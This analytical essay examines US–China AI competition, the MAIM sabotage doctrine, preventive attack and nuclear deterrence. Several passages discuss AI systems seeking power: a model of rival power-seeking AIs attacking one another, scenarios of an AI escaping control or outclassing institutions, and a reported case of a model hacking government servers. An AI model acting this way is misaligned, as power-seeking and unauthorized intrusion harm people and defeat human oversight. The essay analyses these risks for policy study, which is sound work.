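Among countries, AI power is bipolar and lopsided. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, measured by the performance of graphics-chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. Among companies, AI power looks more multipolar, but the leaders are all American. In December 2026, Qi Ruifeng reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

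Reports from earlier in the year gave a very different impression. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

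Much of the apparent reversal came from a change in the test. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions to it. The Kimi model that now ranks twelfth had ranked fourth on the previous version. Qi thinks the harder test is fairer because it measures whether a model can do long, difficult work by itself. If he is right, the earlier figures made the two countries look closer than they were.

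Time is a better measure of whether rivals can respond. Epoch AI, a research group, found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a headline estimate of up to nine months. Epoch AI also found that in early 2026 the best openly downloadable models trailed the best closed models by about four months.

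Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method, because models arrive in jumps. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can match the follower to the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results, and that each method gives a different estimate. The evidence for an American lead of several months is stronger than the evidence for any claim about whether the lead is growing. It also comes mainly from released models, so it could miss a company that doesn't release its best system.

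Other countries hope to make this world multipolar. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, which are trying to build an advantage in chips, energy, data centers or talent. Waltz doubted that middle powers could match the superpowers by joining together. He thought nuclear forces "do not add up," and that reaching the top level would require closer collaboration than European states had found politically possible. Second-rate AI models do not add up to a first-rate one either, even if there are ten of them. Computer chips do add up to some extent, since partners can pool them to train one large model, but the partners would have to agree on a single project and on who controls it.

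### When a lead becomes decisive

A lead of a few months matters more when capability grows faster, as the earlier comparison of doubling times showed. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) applies this point to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader's system might outclass both its competitors' models and ordinary institutions, so that people would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." The leader could also keep the system for itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

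In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when a lead is decisive. They imagine two AIs that seek power for their own goals. Let L be the follower's lag, A the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables the follower, and D the time the follower needs to prepare a defense. The follower starts L later, so its defense is ready after L + D. The leader wins outright if

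A < L + D.

Suppose the lag is 120 days and a defense takes 10. Any attack that takes less than 130 days will succeed, but if the attack takes 200 days, both AIs survive. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone who expects a lag of months and an attack and defense that each take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. In another, an attack takes about twice as long as the lag and defense is quick, and the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. The results differ because the assumed numbers differ, and nobody has good evidence for those numbers.

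The speed of AI development drops out of the formula because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both AIs take equally long to develop. Cotra's concern still matters, since faster progress could shorten the attack while the follower remains a few months behind. Their assumption that the follower cannot begin to defend itself until it has caught up is more doubtful. It may hold for two newly built AIs, but China has armed forces and nuclear weapons whether or not it has a frontier model, and it might sabotage the leader's project before an attack was ready.

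In the model, there is also reason to expect several powers to survive, because a would-be dominator has to defeat all its rivals. If an attack has a 90 percent chance against each and the outcomes are independent, the chance of beating five is 59 percent and of beating ten 35 percent. But the outcomes may not be independent. If all ten rivals run the same vulnerable software, a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, could leave the attacker's chance near 90 percent. The attacker's chance therefore depends on how varied the rivals are as well as how many there are.

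Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI unsure whether it is ahead will be less inclined to attack and more inclined to defend. Waltz said almost the reverse about great powers, that uncertainty over relative strength causes wars. Both claims can be true, because the effect of uncertainty depends on how bad a failed attack would be. Someone who expects failure to be ruinous will hold back when unsure, which is also how Waltz thought nuclear deterrence worked, while someone who expects to lose little will be tempted to attack. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, too, an AI that faces no real penalty for a failed attack will try one even when it is unlikely to succeed.

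Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a weaker case that several AIs would be *safer* than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. Relying on a single dominant AI is then a one-in-ten gamble, while a large population would include a minority on humanity's side, and people could join coalitions as small states do. With ten AIs, the chance that at least one shares human values is 65 percent if their chances are independent, but it could remain close to 10 percent if developers train them in similar ways and make the same mistakes. A friendly minority also has to be strong enough for the other AIs to need it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long conflict among AIs, and they only tentatively prefer several powers.

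The best practical reason to expect several powers is that followers have many ways to catch up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns near the front, so the failure of any one Chinese developer matters little. Qi attributes China's earlier progress to more efficient algorithms, model designs and training, which helped its companies make up for having fewer chips.

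But some of these routes are narrowing. Kaufman and colleagues count copying the leader as a form of internal balancing, and American companies are now trying to limit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Qi suspects that the American lead may also be widening because AI is helping to improve itself, though he acknowledges that release timing might explain the gap.

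Cotra would not rely on keeping several companies evenly matched, because that is hard to arrange and a closer race leaves less room for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside party would have to verify both. The sales rule would let everyone else defend themselves with the leader's model, a protection that balancing is supposed to provide without a law. Linch, a commenter on her essay, thinks a government is more likely to take over the leading companies, partly or fully. That would keep a company from overpowering its own state, but a government would then hold the lead.

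## Preventive attack while a rival is catching up

A leading state has a motive to attack before a rival catches up, and the rival has a motive to attack before the leader gets too far ahead. Sagan's first requirement for stable deterrence is that neither attacks while the balance is still forming.

Waltz thought nuclear states would hold back from attacking a rival for different reasons at different stages of its nuclear program. While the rival clearly has no bomb, an attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation. But the rival can rebuild the nuclear facilities it loses, so the attacker must be ready to strike again or to occupy the country, and Waltz considered either "forbiddingly difficult." Once the rival might have a few warheads, the fear of retaliation described earlier deters an attack.

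*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formula for the later stage. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of mounting it. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by striking and another 1,000 if the strike fails. With a 90 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 112 units to justify the strike. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation would not deter a strike in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, because the loser could not hit back. That depends on whether the loser's forces would survive.

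### What American officers wanted

Sagan doubts that officers weigh the costs as Waltz's statesmen would, and he gives five reasons. Officers tend to see war as inevitable and so better fought now. They are trained to define victory as defeating the enemy, so they give less weight to the diplomatic, moral and domestic costs of an unprovoked attack. They favor offensive and decisive operations, which let them follow their own plans under conditions they control. They plan one step at a time, and so think more about the campaign than its aftermath. Finally, managing the postwar world is the politicians' job.

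His main evidence comes from American planning from 1945 onward. In a secret report in September 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wrote that the United States could not afford to let an enemy strike the first blow. President Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators, and in September 1950 he fired the commandant of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, for advocating it to the press. NSC-68, a government strategy paper from that April, had also advised against it, arguing that bombing would not make Moscow give in, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia, and that many Americans and allies would find the attack repugnant. Yet the Air Force went on supporting the idea in its doctrine manuals, and generals including Curtis LeMay privately sympathized with it.

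The idea resurfaced under President Eisenhower. An Air War College study called Project Control proposed taking over Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and abandoned its alliance with China. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs that waiting would leave American survival to the whims of "proven barbarians." In November 1954 their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a good outcome in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had "atomic plenty." Eisenhower had already answered such arguments that June, when he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, starving and without a government.

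Waltz dismisses the argument about officers because he thinks they are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan concedes that this may be true of military intervention in general. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, for example, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. Some civilians also called for preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews. Sagan answers that officers were its most persistent advocates inside the government and kept favoring it after civilian leaders had ruled it out. He does not claim that the United States came close to launching such a war. Planners also write up options that nobody expects to choose, so their memos are weaker evidence than actual decisions would be.

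Later cases partly support each man. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs thought an attack on China's nuclear sites was feasible and wanted the government to consider using nuclear weapons for it, while senior State Department officials expected China to stay cautious even with a bomb. But civilians in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations were interested enough to ask Moscow to join an attack or stand aside. Moscow refused, and fear of Soviet retaliation was one reason the United States did not attack. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared to strike China, but the Politburo did not approve the plan, partly because Washington had put U.S. nuclear forces on alert.

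Fear of a nuclear response thus restrained both governments, much as Waltz would expect. But they feared a response from a third country that objected, which a strictly bipolar world would not have. Sagan worries more about states in which military officers have the final say. In 1965 Pakistan's military-led government attacked India to seize Kashmir before India could complete an expected build-up. Neither country had nuclear weapons then, so the case is an example of "better now than later" reasoning but not of a failure of nuclear deterrence.

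### Preventive sabotage as a stabilizer

Nobody has good evidence on whether fear of a rival's AI would lead to war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, rates the probability as low. It finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The first situation resembles that of the United States when Truman's generals were pressing for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union.

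Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also see reasons to doubt that a preventive attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States is likely to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI systems were visibly building better ones very quickly. A race would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

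MAIM, the sabotage regime, is meant to turn this danger into a source of stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the fullest statement of it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They start from the premise that a state building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. A state that keeps control may be able to dominate its rivals, perhaps with weapons that defeat their nuclear deterrents, while an AI that escapes control endangers everyone.

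The likeliest route to dominance, in their view, is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people and a short lead could quickly become a decisive one. No government would trust a rival's promise to use such power peacefully, so Hendrycks and his colleagues expect threatened states to act first, moving up a ladder of increasingly severe steps:

1. They spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
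2. They sabotage it covertly, for instance by degrading a training run.
3. They attack it openly by computer.
4. They strike its data centers with missiles or other weapons.
5. They widen the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower steps give the target a chance to back down, and the prospect of the higher ones should discourage it from starting. Hendrycks and his colleagues consider this the default, since the motives and means already exist, but they think it has to be maintained. They say governments should tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill few civilians. They also say governments should avoid fortifying those data centers in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

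Waltz wanted each side to have weapons that nobody could destroy, and he saw vulnerability to attack as a danger of the transition. MAIM instead relies on that vulnerability to keep the peace, by having each side keep its most advanced AI projects within reach of the other's saboteurs. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first.

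*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts much of this description. It says MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compares it to the continuing American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. By the earlier definitions, most of these attacks would be preventive, though Hendrycks and Khoja think a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. The Iran comparison is useful, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The American effort is also still going on, which fits Waltz's warning that one strike may not be enough.

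### Objections and replies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang last revised their paper in April 2025, so the main place to look for answers to critics is the essay Hendrycks and Khoja published that September.

MAIM requires each side to see what the other is building. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that governments watch chips and data centers, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model built at unusually low cost, had surprised them in January 2025. A government might therefore miss a powerful new design, or mistake ordinary investment for a bid for dominance. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

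Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would help. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would be stable. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but cannot tell when to threaten it without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage at first, but espionage has the weaknesses Arnold describes.

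Even a government with excellent spies would need to know which developments in a rival's AI program justify an attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people, and say most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to act. They add that vague threats can also deter rivals. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying a threshold, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the power grid.

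Everyone would notice a blackout, but outsiders would see no clear line crossed when a laboratory's AI goes from doing 80 percent of the research one year to 95 percent the next. Wildeford and Delaney also use the American threat of nuclear retaliation as an argument against MAIM. If that threat protects the power grid from cyberattack, it may protect American data centers too, and then China's threat to sabotage them would be much weaker.

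Another objection is that sabotage may not stop AI progress for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that progress comes partly from better algorithms and hardware, which do not depend on huge clusters of chips in known places. As these improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites, large data centers will eventually become unnecessary, and sabotage could then slow AI progress but not halt it.

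Abecassis doubts that it could do much more even now. He notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going. This mutual sabotage could become a lasting low-level conflict, and its results fall far short of the 99 percent success rate in the earlier calculation.

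Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. In their view, MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can agree on ways to verify what each is doing. They also argue that it can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Threats aimed at recursion could steer the rival toward less risky methods, and defending against sabotage would take money and time. This version is more plausible than one in which nobody attempts dominance, but it differs from Waltz's view, since he expected deterrence to prevent the attempt.

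Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise another problem close to Sagan's. MAIM deters only people who already believe that rivals would sabotage them, and as in the Cuban missile crisis, there is always "someone who doesn't get the word." They do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which is worse. But they warn, for example, that as data centers become harder to hack, missiles may be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a building that it wrongly believes contains the rival's most advanced AI.

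Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security agencies already understand the stakes, and that attitudes change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Where talks fail, early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the first attacks on the escalation ladder are covert. A developer whose training run fails may blame a bug, and one that suspects sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can work without attribution. That is reasonable if the aim is to discourage a rival from seeking dominance, since repeated failures make a project less worth pursuing whoever causes them, but less so if the aim is to send a warning, because the recipient has to know who sent it.

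Two proposals from RAND researchers would drop the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to hide, disperse and harden their facilities in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Mazarr's case depends heavily on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment calls for an attack. If he is wrong, hardening facilities could give a frightened rival a reason to strike before the work is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a race between hardened projects would invite panic.

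### From a false alarm to an attack

When real bids for dominance are rare, even a fairly accurate monitoring system will produce mostly false alarms, so a government considering a preventive attack might often face the wrong target. In a hypothetical case, a government watches 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which 2 percent, or 20, are real bids. Its monitoring catches 90 percent of the real bids, producing 18 correct alarms, but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980 projects, producing 49 false ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 percent, are correct.

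A second agency could help by checking every alarm. If it made mistakes at the same rates as the first, but independently, about 87 percent of the alarms that passed both checks would be real, though the government would miss about four of the 20 real bids instead of two. If the second agency relied on the same satellite pictures and the same informant, it would repeat the first one's mistakes, and the share of alarms that were real would stay near 27 percent.

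A government might attack anyway. Let L be the harm it avoids by stopping a real bid, and W the harm it causes by attacking a harmless project. Attacking looks worthwhile if

0.27 × L > 0.73 × W,

which is true whenever L is more than about 2.7 times W. A government that expects a real bid to end in its own subjugation could easily put L that high. It would then attack while believing that it was probably making a mistake. The formula even flatters the attack a little, since it assumes that sabotage always stops a real bid and provokes no retaliation.

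Sagan's five reasons suggest how an organization could distort this judgment without anyone being reckless or dishonest. Officers who see conflict as inevitable will tend to think more than 2 percent of projects are bids for dominance. If they assume 10 percent, they will believe two-thirds of their alarms are real. Officers who leave diplomacy and the aftermath to politicians will underestimate W. Officers who prefer to take the initiative will find reasons not to wait for the second agency's report.

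The alarm also changes as it moves through the organization. An analyst might write that a data center's purchases are "consistent with" a recursion and list three innocent explanations. A summary for senior officials might mention the recursion but omit the explanations. Sagan's point about categories also applies. Once a list of "destabilizing projects" exists, people will treat a place on it as a fact about the project. A cyber unit that has spent two years getting into the data center's network may want to use its access before someone finds and closes it. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that a cyber command "does not need much excuse" to prepare such attacks. They offer this as evidence that states will take the threat seriously, but it also means that an attack plan would already exist when the false alarm occurred.

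Truman and Eisenhower stopped their generals because the question reached them and they had time to think about it. In an AI alarm, the question might not reach the president, and there might be no time to think about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd et al., 2025) describes exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures include some of the civilian checks that Sagan credits with stopping a preventive war.

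Suppose the cyber unit ruins a training run at a company that was only building a commercial product. The company restarts the run, tightens its security and refuses to let foreign inspectors near its trade secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But an innocent company might do the same after a break-in. If harmless projects and real bids respond alike, the chance that this one is real remains 27 percent, even though the attacker has escalated.

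The alarm could even start with an attack that no government ordered. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), a column by Cory Alpert, warns that an AI system could start a war that nobody wants. Alpert cites an OpenAI model's hack of Australian government servers, which was reported during President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese AI laboratory and Beijing had been expecting American sabotage, Chinese officials might well have concluded that the sabotage had begun.

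Organizations can also err toward doing nothing. Officials who think superintelligence is science fiction may dismiss a correct warning, and agencies used to treating AI training as ordinary business may never issue one. A president would probably insist on deciding personally whether to bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country, and judging by the 1950s, most would refuse. Covert sabotage is cheaper, easier to deny and less likely to get a president's scrutiny, so organizational bias can influence it more than it can influence a decision to go to war.

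## Whether a losing side could still retaliate

Even if no rival attacks while the balance is forming, deterrence depends on Sagan's second requirement, that each side's forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. A vulnerable force gives an enemy a reason to destroy it and its owner a reason to fire it early. When both sides have such forces, Waltz wrote, each may be tempted to launch a surprise attack simply because it fears one from the other.

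Waltz expects states to meet this requirement because "no state wants delicate forces." But Sagan notes that Waltz blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" when the superpowers built far more weapons than he thought deterrence needed. Sagan asks why fuzzy thinking could not also make a state protect its weapons badly.

### How armed forces neglected survival

Sagan gives other reasons besides the cost of shelters to expect militaries to neglect protecting their weapons. New ways of protecting weapons often need new units, which existing units resist. Officers who plan to strike first see little point in preparing to absorb a strike. Routines can reveal where weapons are hidden, and organizations rarely change a routine until it has failed.

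In the mid-1950s the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases near the Soviet Union. The plan followed habits from the Second World War, when enemy aircraft had not threatened American long-range bomber bases. Now a surprise Soviet attack could have caught the bombers on the ground. Air force rules increased the danger by placing each base's facilities close together to save on pipelines, roads and utilities. When civilian analysts at RAND pointed out the danger, officers in the command resisted, fearing outside interference and embarrassment before Congress. The plan changed only after the analysts bypassed the command and briefed senior air force leaders.

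The navy's leaders did not want ballistic missile submarines, which later became the hardest American weapons to destroy. They worried that missiles would take money from traditional programs, and thought the Strategic Air Command should pay for them. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, because they saw their job as sinking ships with torpedoes. Supporters inside the navy eventually had to seek backing from the Killian Committee, a group of civilian outsiders.

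China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. Technical problems and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution explain part of the delay, but officers in the missile force also kept asking for more missiles without pressing for ways to protect the ones they had. The force began to hide missiles successfully in caves and under camouflage only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's proposal in 1975.

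These cases are good evidence that survivable forces come late and that officers often need a push from civilians, but weaker evidence that deterrence fails in the meantime, since nobody attacked the American bomber bases or China's exposed missiles. Sagan's clearest example of failure involves conventional weapons. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser said Israel's fear of them was a deterrent. Egypt's dawn patrols always landed at 7:30, so the Israelis attacked at 7:45, while the pilots were having breakfast, and destroyed most of the force within hours.

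### Waltz's few hidden weapons

Waltz answers that a nuclear force needs very little to survive. A small state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies suspect that it has more. An attacker would have to know how many weapons there were, where they were, and that the state would not move or fire them first. A 1979 study judged that the Soviet Union had almost certainly located virtually every Chinese missile and aircraft. Waltz replies that "virtually" was not good enough, because no Soviet objective was worth losing even a few cities.

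A losing side is more likely to be able to retaliate if the attacker must deal with each of its weapons separately. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 hidden weapons. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 36 percent chance of destroying them all.

One lapse can expose many weapons at once, even if they are hidden in different places, when they all rely on the same communications link. In the early 1970s the US Navy tapped a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk that the Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific all relied on. The Soviet navy had left many messages unencrypted because it considered those waters safe, and a sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor near the cable. The messages revealed the submarines' patrol plans, so an American submarine could trail each one. Moscow learned of the tap only when an American spying for the Soviets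 disclosed it.

### Nuclear arsenals and advanced AI

The United States, China and Russia already have nuclear forces that could punish an AI leader. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the future of those forces matters more than who wins the AI race. The winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, but if AI lets the winner disarm its rivals, the winner could demand tribute or annex territory.

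Goldstein and Salib take seriously a scenario from the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which sensors find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones disable them. They are unsure it would work. Nuclear weapons are old, simple technology and are not on a network, so hackers cannot reach them directly. Submarines are scattered across the oceans, and physics limits the distance at which their sounds are usable. But they acknowledge that advanced AI might help hackers get into the systems that transmit launch orders.

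Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think deterrence will probably survive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to defeat a retaliatory force: destroy all the weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or intercept any missiles that are still launched.

AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of their wakes. But seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. The attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Missiles on trucks are an easier target for AI, which is already good at picking objects out of images. A state can protect these missiles with decoys or with netting over the roads. Such defenses matter in an AI race because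 a state with worse AI can still use them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider missile defense similarly unpromising, because decoys cost less than interceptors. A proposed American system might cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. They think hacking is the most plausible way for AI to cut weapons off from their commanders, though it might only delay retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government.

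Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a rival's real submarines, or safely test malware on its command network, because the test might look like the start of a war. A president would therefore have to risk the country on an attack plan that had never been tested on its real targets. This reason for restraint does not depend much on how capable AI becomes.

Whether the threat of retaliation still deters an attack depends on whether the attacker needs complete success. Winter-Levy says most academics think it does, since even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favored "damage limitation," on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Waltz strongly agrees with the academics, but his argument assumes that the attacker can tolerate the consequences of not attacking. Leaders who expected a rival's AI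 to subjugate them permanently might accept losses that Waltz thought no government would risk.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, more than physics, has made disarming strikes infeasible. Satellites with radar and lasers could search the oceans for submarines, underwater drones could follow the ones detected, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could catch surviving missiles. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of designing and building this equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s.

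This is demanding even by Pimpale's own numbers. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of the interceptor that stops it from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold cut would only make the two cost the same, before counting decoys. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and overheads make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require large savings in parts and production, which Pimpale expects but cannot yet demonstrate. But a much richer attacker might not need such a favorable cost ratio.

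### What an insecure nuclear state might do

Fear of a disarming strike can do harm even if such a strike is impossible. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. AI offers nuclear forces speed and endurance but makes them somewhat less reliable. A state has little reason to accept that trade if it is sure it could retaliate anyway, but much more if it expects to lose its weapons or its leaders within minutes.

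Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has pursued a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would also be more tempted by automation, but acknowledges that there is not yet evidence to test such claims. Another possible explanation he offers is that authoritarian rulers distrust their soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot disobey. Russia and North Korea fit both explanations, so they cannot show which matters more.

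If Horowitz is right, a state with a large AI lead has some reason to convince its rivals that their arsenals are safe. Goldstein and Salib write that a frightened rival might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps canceling the launch. It could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. These measures would make retaliation more certain but raise the risk of accidental or unauthorized use, and organizations like those Sagan studied would have to run them.

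### Retaliation without nuclear weapons

Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have AI ambitions but no nuclear weapons, and no AI company has any. Even a nuclear state can credibly threaten nuclear war only over what it values most. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could do so over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A nuclear state that lost the AI race might keep its own territory safe but lose much of its influence elsewhere. So it matters whether AI rivals could retaliate without nuclear weapons.

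A losing state might still be able to retaliate if it had an AI capability that survived sabotage. Pimpale warns states that are falling behind to act early, because a rival with a large lead will already have trained very capable AIs. Having already trained a model could also protect the state that is behind, since a model is a file and copies of it are easier to hide than warheads. To retaliate, the state would also need enough hidden computing power to run the model and some way to use it to hurt the attacker.

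An AI developer has reasons to neglect its ability to retaliate, much as the Strategic Air Command neglected its bases. Concentrating chips in a few large sites saves money, and chips held in reserve earn nothing. Each extra copy of a model also gives spies another chance to steal it. A government could pay for a protected reserve, but it would have to overrule the company's ordinary business judgment, as civilians overruled the navy's judgment.

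Economic or cyber retaliation may do too little damage to deter an attack. By the earlier formula, retaliation deters only if its probability times its damage exceeds the attacker's gain. If a retaliatory cyberattack would do only half as much damage as dominance is worth to the leader, even certain retaliation would not be enough. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously." The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have little power to make it do what they want. That record concerns attempts to change a government's behavior, which may be harder than deterring an attack. But it suggests that governments will bear a lot of economic pain over things they care about, and AI dominance would presumably be one of them.

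Cyber threats are also hard to make credible. China can parade its missile launchers through Beijing without making them much less useful, but if it revealed how it had broken into an American network, the Americans would fix the vulnerability. Nuclear arsenals are the only available means of retaliation that come close to what Waltz had in mind, so deterrence between AI powers would rest mostly on them.

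### A transition with no clear end

Waltz granted that every nuclear state goes through a period when its forces are crude, but he expected the period to pass. He relied on the strategist Bernard Brodie's point that weapons that do not have to fight their own kind remain useful after better ones are built. Battleships had to fight other battleships, so older ones became obsolete when Britain launched the more powerful *Dreadnought* in 1906. But an old missile can still destroy a city after the enemy has built a better one. A state that reaches safety can therefore stay there with some upkeep. Waltz allowed an exception for a breakthrough in missile defense.

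AI is more like the battleship, because newer models can make older ones obsolete. A hidden model that could cripple a rival's power grid this year may be useless next year against defenses built by a newer model. A state that secures its AI capability against current AI may still be vulnerable to later AI. Advanced AI might also produce a breakthrough in missile defense or submarine detection, a possibility Waltz set aside. In that case, even established nuclear powers would be back in the transition.

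Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If an advance that endangers a state's retaliatory force arrives every 24 months and the state needs 6 months to respond, the state is vulnerable a quarter of the time. If the advances come every 6 months and the response takes 9, the state never catches up. China took more than fifteen years to secure its first nuclear force, though later adjustments could be much quicker.

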